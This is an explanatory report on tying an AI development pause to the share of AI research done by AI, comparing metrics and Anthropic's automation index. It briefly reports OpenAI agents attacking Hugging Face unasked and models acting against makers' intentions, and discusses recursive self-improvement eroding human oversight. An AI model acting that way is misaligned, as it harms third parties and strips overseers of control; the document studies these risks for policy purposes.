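# AI's share of AI research as a trigger for pausing AI development

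## Why a pause might be tied to AI's share of AI research

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes choosing ideas, running experiments and analysing the results. As AI takes over more of it, some researchers, company heads and legislators want developers to slow down or stop before AI systems can improve themselves without people. Such a pause needs a trigger: a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges developers or governments to pause once it is met. Under one proposal, developers would track the share of AI R&D done by AI and stop when it passed a set level.

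### The stages and inputs of AI research

There is not yet a widely accepted breakdown of what AI researchers do, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable sketch. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and academia. The report draws on a small study of researchers and engineers that divided the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and reading other people's work. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order designs a comparison to test this, writes the code, watches the run for crashes, and then decides whether any gain is real or due to chance. At most companies, research scientists do more of the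 choosing and designing, while research engineers write the code and keep the runs going, though the two jobs overlap a good deal.

AI research uses two inputs, labour and compute. Research labour is the thinking, coding and checking, whether staff or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and training runs, not counting what is needed to run the AI workers. AI can multiply labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. A lab whose staff suddenly had ten times as many good ideas would still have to test them on the same chips.

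AI has moved into the stages unevenly. The fullest public account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that the maker of the Claude models published in June 2026. Claude, the company reports, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. One of its standing tests gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (The multiple depends heavily on how much slack the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real training speed-up.)

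Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

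AI agents have also run one whole project with little help. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

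### The feedback loop

The fear behind the proposal dates back at least to 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The current version of the argument starts with AI well short of that level. AI does some of the research that produces a better AI system, perhaps one that learns more from the same compute. The better system can do tasks the old one couldn't, so more research gets done in the next round and the next improvement arrives sooner. The end point would be full recursive self-improvement, where AI designs and trains its own successor without needing people.

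The loop may not speed up. Improvements may get harder to find, or one task that is hard to automate may hold up all the others. Toner and colleagues noticed that participants in their workshop kept talking past each other because they pictured this process differently. Some expected an explosion, in which AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and every bottleneck is soon overcome. A "fizzle" begins with the same rising automation, but each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the next. Others cited Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the remaining parts limit the overall speed. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A fourth view, the "expanding pie", is that people will keep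 discovering new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do, and so stay central even if progress is very fast.

The workshop found that evidence may not settle this argument ahead of time, which is a problem for anyone designing a trigger. People who expect slow progress can describe each newly automated task as one of the easy ones, while those who expect fast progress can blame each failure on poor software tools.

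More recent evidence has so far favoured the faster scenarios. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks on the investigation behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People still controlled the research, so it remains open whether AI would keep speeding up its own development without them.

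Toner and colleagues give two reasons to pause before AI can do AI research unaided. People would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and they would have less time to react to the results. A company might also keep its best models to itself, so research could speed up greatly with few visible effects outside the company. Anthropic also worries that, because today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions, such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. On this argument, a pause that began only once AI did the research unaided would begin when staff were least able to make use of it.

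### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

During 2026 the argument moved from workshops to the heads of AI companies. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most advanced models, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its next generation. His other reason for pacing development was an incident in which a swarm of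 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a day.

The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except in safety work. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and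 postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

This kind of pacing falls well short of a pause, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some critics think the waiting period would achieve little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that 60 days of waiting would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects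 instead that the fixed costs of such rules would favor giant companies and crush small ones.

The waiting period starts whenever a company finishes training a sufficiently advanced model, regardless of AI's share of the research. Amodei would also let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values. This leaves open how much automation is too much, and a trigger based on AI's share is one way to answer that question.

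### What a trigger has to do

According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions have been met. Of these, the trigger has to work before anyone has agreed that there is an emergency.

The main reason to define the trigger in advance is that the two camps at the Georgetown workshop could each explain away almost any result after the fact, but they might still agree beforehand on what would count. The wording also has to be precise enough that it can't easily be reinterpreted when the time comes. Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed that threshold (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential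 RSI in 2027*). Whether she is right depends on how one reads "dramatic", and a company under competitive pressure has a strong incentive to read it narrowly.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to tell when the condition has been met. This is hard because almost all the relevant data sit inside a few firms. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to withhold information that could speed up its rivals. That is a good commercial reason, and it would apply to any trigger that relied on the details of how a lab does its research.

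A trigger set at full automation, when people are no longer involved in the research, would probably come too late. In May, METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that its argument missed the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before full automation. By November, METR was reporting such an acceleration. There may also be little warning before the last step. Setting research direction is likely to be among the last things AI learns to do, and Toner and colleagues expect little data on progress there until shortly before full automation.

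Moving the trigger earlier raises the risk of pausing unnecessarily. Some people at the workshop saw AI research tools as a mundane change, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, and a rule that counted every kind of machine help might halt a field because its software had improved. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Governments that had paused once without cause would also probably be slower to do it again.

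### The appeal of a single percentage

"AI does X% of the research" looks promising against these demands. It is a single number, simple enough to write into a law. It seems to run smoothly from 0, where people do all the research, to 100, where they do none, so a rule could set a threshold in between and everyone could watch the figure approach it. Reaching 100 would be the feared event itself. The number also describes actual work inside companies, whereas benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, miss much of what makes real research difficult. When Toner and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no benchmark for proposing ideas or setting strategy.

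They also note that figures on how companies use AI lag behind what the systems can do, because work is counted only after staff hand it over to AI. Knowing AI's share isn't enough to tell which of the rival pictures is true. At 90%, research might be advancing rapidly, or it might be held up by the other 10%.

A more basic problem is that one company can truthfully publish very different percentages. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* covers a September release in which the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D and collaborates on about 90% of its staff's work. Claude can hardly have been doing less in September than in May. The figures differ because the first counts lines of code, which come from one stage of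 research, while the other two cover all the work and measure how large a part Claude plays in it. A rule to pause at 50% would have stopped Anthropic in the spring if it counted code, but the company would still have been only about halfway to the limit in September if the rule counted work that Claude leads.

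## Choosing what the share counts: tasks, hours, spending or results

A rule that limits AI's share of research has to specify what the share measures, as Anthropic's 80% and 26% figures illustrate. It could be the fraction of research tasks that AI does, with every task counting equally or longer tasks counting for more. It could also be a fraction of researchers' time, of the company's spending, or of the progress that would disappear without AI. These measures can give very different answers for the same company in the same week, as an invented example illustrates.

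### The example lab

The example lab employs 100 researchers. Before AI, every 100 hours of their work consisted of 50 hours of coding, 20 of running experiments, 15 of analysing results, and 15 of choosing research directions and reviewing one another's work. AI now does the coding and runs the experiments in a tenth of the time. The coding takes five hours, which a researcher spends instructing the AI and waiting for it to finish, and the experiments take two. The other work still takes 30 hours, for a total of 37. The lab has kept all its staff and uses the time saved to do about 2.7 times as much research, with the same mix of work.

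Each year the lab pays $50 million in salaries, $20 million to run its AI workers and $230 million for research compute. The salary and research compute amounts are the same as before the lab used AI.

| What the share counts | Formula | Example lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, plain count | tasks AI does ÷ all tasks | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Pre-AI hours | hours AI's tasks took before AI ÷ hours all tasks took before AI | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
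| Present working time | hours AI's tasks take now ÷ hours all tasks take now | 7 ÷ 37 = 19% |
| Labour bill | cost of AI workers ÷ (cost of AI workers + salaries) | 20 ÷ 70 = 29% |
| Results | 1 − (progress without AI ÷ progress with AI) | 1 − 37 ÷ 100 = 63% |

All five figures are correct. Under a law requiring a pause at 50%, the lab would have to stop if the share counted tasks, pre-AI hours or results, but could carry on for some time if it counted present working time or the labour bill.

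### Tasks and hours

A plain count of tasks needs the least data. Someone at the lab lists the tasks and decides whether AI does each one. The result depends heavily on how finely that person divides the work. If the example lab listed writing, testing and debugging code as three tasks, AI would do four tasks out of six, or 67%. If the lab kept coding as one task but split choosing directions and reviewing into two, AI would do two out of five, or 40%. A company close to a legal limit on AI's share would have a reason to prefer the second list.

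No natural unit of work settles what the share should count. Economists often start from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, instead use much smaller "atomistic" tasks, and point out that a single O*NET task mixes many of these, some easy for a machine and some hard. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, doubts that work really divides into units of any size. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, he noted that the first modern task-based model of the economy appeared in 1998, a year after O*NET. He thinks economists would probably have built a different kind of model if people had collected different data. He still finds task models useful for qualitative insight, but a legal threshold needs stronger support than that.

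Historical data on task shares are also poor. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who study how automation has driven growth, asked ChatGPT to estimate the fraction of tasks automated in each sector at different dates.

Weighting each task by the time it took before AI keeps the share from depending on how the lab divides up its task list. However finely the lab splits coding, the pieces still add up to 50 hours. The share also stays at 70% whether AI does the coding in a tenth of the time or a hundredth. This stability is useful in a trigger because the number moves only when AI takes on more of the work. "Task share" will mean this version unless otherwise described.

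The data are harder to get, because the lab needs to know how long each kind of work took before AI. Old project logs might help, and so might timing people who do the tasks without AI, but memories of working without AI get less reliable every year. Some of today's work also has no pre-AI hours to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI that proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, gives the example of reviewing logs of what AI systems did. Researchers may spend much of their week on this, but it would add nothing to the numerator or the denominator of the share.

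The mix of work can also change. Suppose the example lab wrote twice as much code for each project because coding had become easier. With the extra code, a project would once have taken 150 hours, including 120 on tasks AI now does, so AI's share would rise to 80% even if the extra code were useless. A lab can avoid this by keeping the old mix of work as its weights, but that mix describes its research less well over time.

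Recording how researchers spend their time as they work avoids relying on their memory. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for directing AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. Companies would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. They consider this moderately feasible, though employees may object on privacy grounds, and the software can't record thinking done away from the screen.

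The bigger difficulty with present time as a trigger is that the figure can fall as AI improves. At the example lab, staff spent no time on AI-run tasks before they had AI, and they now spend 19% of their time on them. If the AI became ten times faster again, those tasks would take 0.7 hours out of 30.7, or about 2%. A low figure could therefore mean that AI does almost nothing, or that it does most of the work so quickly that it takes little staff time. The time logs are more useful for finding where human effort still goes. Analysis, choosing directions and review take up 81% of the lab's working week, so these tasks are what hold the research back.

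### Spending

Spending is the easiest of these quantities for an outsider to check, because companies already keep accounts. The labour-bill version measures AI workers' share of what the lab pays for staff and AI workers combined, which is 29%. Its main weakness is that it changes with prices. If the cost of running the AI workers halved, the share would fall from 29% to 17% while AI did exactly the same work. A developer running its own models would also have to decide whether to charge itself only the cost of chips and electricity or the much higher price its customers pay.

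Chan and colleagues propose a broader measure, the capital share of AI R&D spending:

100 × compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending, including labour, compute and other costs

One proposed measure is the share of R&D spending that goes to compute rather than salaries, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. The proposal rates this measure as highly feasible, because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of R&D would make companies easier to compare. But the share could also rise because a company invests in larger training runs, chip prices go up, or the company wastes compute.

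At the example lab, the capital share barely changed when AI workers arrived. Compute went from $230 million of a $280 million budget, or 82%, to $250 million of $300 million, or 83%. The AI workers do 70% of what the staff used to do, but they add only one percentage point because the lab already spends so much on research compute. If the lab had instead doubled its research compute and hired no AI workers, the capital share would have reached 90%.

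Chan and colleagues' partial remedy is to combine the capital share with a breakdown of compute by use, including training, experiments, running AI workers inside the company, and serving customers. For the example lab, this would show AI workers' share of R&D compute rising from zero to 8%. Comparing internal use with customer use would also help distinguish automation from ordinary growth. But the breakdown is one of the most sensitive things a company could disclose, since rivals could learn from it both how much compute the company has and how well it uses it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

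The number of researchers is another possible sign of automation, and outsiders can partly estimate it from sources such as LinkedIn. Headcount might fall if AI lets fewer people do the same research. Chan and colleagues would leave out product, legal and marketing staff and break down the rest by team. But the example lab kept all 100 people and did more research, although the same automation would have let it do the old amount with 37. Chan and colleagues note that headcount might even rise as AI improves, because people become more valuable while the research still has to wait for something that only they can do.

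Money spent on compute eventually pays for a good deal of human labour, including designing the chips, building the factory, laying the cables and maintaining the cooling. Trammell's network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by following the spending back through the supply chain. It divides each supplier's income into wages and the return to owners of machines, buildings and other capital, then does the same for that supplier's own suppliers, and so on, until all the money has gone to labour or to capital. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, Trammell put this share at around 50% for US computer and electronic products and said that it had been very stable. He argued that, in this sense, nothing has yet been completely automated.

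If that 50% also applied to the example lab's compute, $125 million of its $300 million budget would ultimately go to capital, and the network-adjusted share would be 42%, about half the ordinary capital share. A share of 100% would mean that AI research could sustain itself with no human labour anywhere, including in the chip factories and the power stations. That would be an important event, but it is a poor trigger for a pause, because the example lab's share would still be only about 50% if it dismissed every researcher and left all the research to AI with the same compute budget. The share would also be difficult to calculate for a single lab, since official statistics on supply chains cover whole industries and the lab can't inspect its suppliers' payrolls.

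### Results

None of these measures directly addresses the worry behind a pause, which is that AI will make AI research go much faster. The results version asks how much progress would disappear if the AI did. Without AI, the example lab's staff would need 100 hours for what they now do in 37, so they would progress at 37% of the present speed, and the loss is 63%. (This assumes that progress keeps pace with research work, which may fail if the lab runs short of research compute.)

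No company record contains this number, because it compares the lab with a hypothetical version of itself without AI. The best substitute is an experiment in which people do some tasks with AI and similar tasks without it. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. However, skilled researchers are expensive to recruit, and the measured gap will depend on their skill and the tasks chosen. Surveys of staff are much cheaper, but people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they take it for granted. Staff who have stopped writing code may also get worse at it. If so, the example lab would at first lose more than 63% if it switched off the AI.

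People contribute 100% under the same test that gives AI 63%. If the researchers left, nobody would analyse the results or choose what to do next, and the research would stop. The two contributions add up to 163%, so people's contribution is not simply the 37% left over after AI's.

This happens because most of the output needs both. Of every 100 units of research the lab now produces, staff alone could produce 37 and AI alone could produce none, so the other 63 depend on having both. Removing the AI would lose those 63 units, and removing the staff would lose all 100. Adding the two losses counts the 63 units twice, which accounts for the extra 63%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare labour and capital to left and right shoes. Losing either shoe makes the pair useless, so each one "contributes" 100%.

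In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a well-known way to make the contributions add up to 100%, which is to average what each participant adds across every possible order of joining. If the staff join first, they add 37 and the AI then adds 63. If the AI joins first, it adds nothing and the staff add all 100. On average, the AI contributes 31.5% and the staff 68.5%. This is a fair way to divide a prize, but neither number measures how much faster the lab goes because of its AI. For a trigger, it is better to report the 63% alone and not treat the remainder as the human share.

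The loss from removing people would make an especially bad trigger. It stays at 100% as long as the research includes one essential task that only people can do, however small, and drops sharply once AI learns that task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", and in their model of the economy, weak links hold back growth much as in Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues worry that automating the last weak links could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing their own metrics.

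A task share can also rise with no effect on results. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than a worker, so productivity rises only later, as the machine improves. Suppose the example lab's AI learned to do the analysis, but was no faster or cheaper than the staff it replaced. The task share would jump from 70% to 85%, while the share of progress that would be lost without AI would stay at 63%. A trigger based on tasks would therefore tend to come earlier than one based on results, which may be an advantage if the aim is to stop before the speed-up.

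### What AI could do and what it does

The shares discussed so far count work that AI has already taken over, but some forecasters count work it could take over. In the best-known example, Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest usefulness to matching people at all mental work. He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the whole economy to the point when it could readily automate 100%. His median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson expected AI to contribute to AI research somewhat earlier than to other work, so AI could probably readily automate well over 20% of a lab's own tasks by the time takeoff began.

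*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar idea into a model of how AI might affect the economy. It calculates the fraction of tasks that AI can do from the compute used in the largest training run, adjusted for the extra computing that a model does while answering. The fraction rises smoothly until AI can do every economically relevant task. Training compute is much easier for a regulator to measure than tasks, but the calculation also needs a figure for how much compute would be enough to automate everything, and no one knows that figure. Under this method, a pause set at some percentage of automatable tasks would amount to a compute limit based on a guess.

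Asking experts doesn't settle the number either. In the survey for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the median estimate was that 21.5% of human tasks were feasible to automate at the time, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Davidson's measure covers only cognitive tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a loose comparison would put the start of his takeoff no later than 2019, years before AI wrote much of any lab's code. People can sincerely call a task feasible to automate when no one is close to automating it.

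One reason for the gap is that tasks depend on one another. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell gave an example from Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper estimating which work tasks language models could do. Mishkin had to write him an email about the limits of task-based models and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to study it before the call, which would have taken longer than writing it herself. Someone rating the two tasks separately would conclude that AI could do one of them and might predict that her productivity would double. In practice she would keep doing both, and the AI would have no effect on her productivity.

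The same thing could easily happen at the example lab. Researchers might keep analysing results themselves even once AI could do it, because that is how they learn enough to choose the next direction. AI would then be able to do 85% of the work but would still do only 70%. If AI later learned to choose directions as well, researchers would have no reason to keep either task, and the share AI does could go from 70% to 100% almost at once. Trammell expects this pattern more generally, with the effects of automation arriving later than task models predict and then more suddenly.

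A trigger set at 80% of the work that AI does might therefore give no warning, whereas one set at 80% of the work that AI could do would take effect while people were still choosing the directions. The second kind would also catch a company that held back from using its AI to stay under the limit. Its drawback is that someone would have to test what the AI can do, since the company's records show only what the AI has done. Chan and colleagues treat such tests as leading indicators, though good scores may not show how far away real automation is.

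## Listing research tasks and rating how far AI does them

To report its task share, a lab has to list its research tasks, judge how far AI does each one, and decide how much each counts. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at such a list and includes a scale for rating the tasks. Anthropic adopted the scale three months later and used it to produce the 26% figure. Both efforts rely heavily on judgement, and a single doubtful rating can move a share by tens of percentage points.

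### A task list for AI research

The O*NET database, where economists usually start, is too coarse for rating how far AI does AI research. It covers about 1,000 US occupations, and the closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, nearly everything an AI engineer does involves software. Anyone rating that task would have to average work that AI already finishes alone with work that it can't begin, so the rating would be a poor guide to either. O*NET's designers set out to describe the whole US economy before language models existed, so they had no reason to cover a small new profession in detail.

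Without a task list, forecasters have mostly extended trends in things that are easier to measure. Some extend the growth in compute until there seems to be enough for an automated researcher. Others extend METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tests behind the time horizon leave out much of a researcher's job. An AI that can adapt a small language model to a new purpose may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. With a task list, a forecaster can check which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

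Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew up the Epoch AI list by reading earlier work and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle, and each has its own inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs to the fourth category, "Run", might be a benchmark and its supporting software, and the output might be final results. The three parts of "Run" are monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing problems as they arise, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that customers use fast and stable. Each part breaks down into tasks, and the whole list has more than sixty.

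The customer service part doesn't fit well in a trigger. Keeping a product online does little to improve the next model, and Chan and colleagues exclude staff who build products from their proposed count of researchers. If a company's list included a lot of customer-facing work that people still did, AI's share would look lower than it was in research alone.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if it contained parts that AI would plausibly take over at very different times. This makes each entry uniform enough to describe with one rating. They also went into more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

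Because this splits the work people still do into more tasks, counting every task equally would make AI's share look smaller. A lab that adopted the list would do better to weight each task by the hours people spent on it before AI.

Denain, Kwon and Ho also considered organising the list by the stages of building a model, which are pre-training (learning from a huge body of text), post-training (refining the model's behaviour) and inference (answering users). They decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under several stages and others would fit under none. Training is also messier in practice than the stage names suggest.

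### The six automation levels

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The table lists the levels, AL0 to AL5, and shows what each could look like for one task at the example lab, monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI does | Monitoring a training run at the example lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0: not used | Adds nothing | Staff watch the charts and get up at night when the run crashes |
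| AL1: marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work gets done | A researcher asks what an error message means |
| AL2: assists | Meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs each morning, and a researcher reads them and looks for faults |
| AL3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | AI runs the checks a researcher asks for and suggests a cause, and the researcher decides how to restart the run |
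| AL4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds faults and prepares fixes, and a researcher approves them |
| AL5: autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going, and staff see only the finished model |

The levels describe how much of a task people hand over to AI. They don't measure how much faster the work goes, or how good it is.

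AL3 and AL4 are hard to tell apart because AI may do nearly all the typing at both levels. The difference is whether a person directs the steps or mainly checks the outcome. Suppose the example lab rated coding and running experiments at AL4 and everything else at AL1, so that its share at AL4 or above was 70%, the same as its task share. A second rater might notice that researchers spend five hours instructing the AI on coding that once took 50, and consider this close direction. Coding would then drop to AL3 and the share at AL4 or above would fall to 20%, with no change in how the lab works.

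Dividing research into smaller tasks limits how much a disagreement over any one rating can change AI's share. If coding were split into ten tasks of five hours each, a disagreement over one of them would move the share by only five percentage points. Smaller tasks would not correct for a rater who consistently rated AI too highly.

Averaging the levels would also make the number steadier. Weighted by pre-AI hours, the example lab would average 3.1, or 2.6 with coding at AL3. But an average treats every step on the scale as equal. A lab with all its work at AL3 would average 3.0, and so would a lab with 60% at AL5 and 40% at AL0. People would still direct all the research at the first lab, while most research at the second would go on without them. The share of work that has reached a chosen level is a more useful measure for a trigger.

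Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that others could find better methods, such as internal benchmarks for each task. Companies could also survey researchers on how much AI helps with each task, or sort records of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". Anthropic's Clio system already sorts customers' conversations in a similar way while protecting their privacy.

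### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its compute. The first measure is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and the index uses the Epoch AI levels.

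Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This lets it rate far more work than staff could read, but it also means that Claude was rating its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across the industry. An auditor would have to assess whether outsiders could trust such ratings, but even if the ratings are honest, a rule-maker still has to choose a cut-off.

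| Level that counts as AI doing the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 | Under a rule to pause at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL3 or above | over 90% | Anthropic would have to pause |
| AL4 or above | 26% | Anthropic could continue |
| AL5 | none | Anthropic could continue |

The over-90% figure includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at exactly AL3, and less than 10% was below it. In February, less than 1% had been at AL4.

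The large block of work at AL3 matters more for a trigger than the 26% does. It is one level below the AL4 cut-off, and moving up mostly means that staff give the AI a goal instead of directing it more closely. A better model or an instruction from managers could lead staff to do this across many tasks at once. A company near its limit could also lower its number by telling staff to supervise more closely, without making the model any less capable. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

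Two figures six months apart are also a poor guide to when the share would reach a limit. If the AL4 share kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% around February 2027. If it kept growing by the same factor each month, it would double about every five or six weeks and pass 50% by early October 2026. The share can't grow that way for long, since it can't exceed 100%, but it might do so long enough to pass the limit between two reports. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, and a rule that relied on them would need them about every month.

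The zero at AL5 depends partly on how strictly one reads the level. Epoch AI applies it to one task at a time and allows a little human involvement. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, AI at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without anyone's help, which covers several tasks on the Epoch list. An AI that restarted crashed training runs overnight on its own could be at AL5 for that task under Epoch's reading but not under Anthropic's, because it had not chosen the problem. A law that used the term AL5 without defining it would let a company choose the stricter reading.

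Later evidence is consistent with a low figure at AL5, though it doesn't measure the same thing. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's investigation of how fast the company's research was speeding up. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement.

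METR's investigation estimated the pace of progress, not how much of the work AI does, so it doesn't update the index. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar metrics regularly, with a public method, so that people could compare the numbers over time and perhaps between labs. To make their numbers comparable, labs would need to agree on the list of tasks, the records and the weights as well as the names of the levels. A company that divided its work into large projects might find that AI led few of them from start to finish, while one that counted each request to an agent might find that AI led most of them.

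The definition of AI R&D matters too, because a rule might exempt safety research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does. According to Mint, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute during one week in July, and about 12% of the compute for the part of the research that AI drove. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative, and that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people. If safety does make up a larger part of the AI-driven work than of the rest, exempting it would lower AI's share of the company's R&D. On these figures, the effect would be much smaller than that of moving the cut-off by one level.

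### Work that the list or the records miss

An index built from written records will tend to miss work that leaves few records. AI agents log nearly everything they do, but a researcher may settle on a new direction during a walk or a conversation over lunch. Suppose the example lab's records captured all the coding and experiments but only half of the other 30 hours. AI's share would then appear to be 70 hours out of 85, or 82%, instead of 70%. A lab could correct for this only if it could estimate the missing hours. The unrecorded work probably includes much of the thinking that AI does worst, so the error is likely to make automation look further along than it is.

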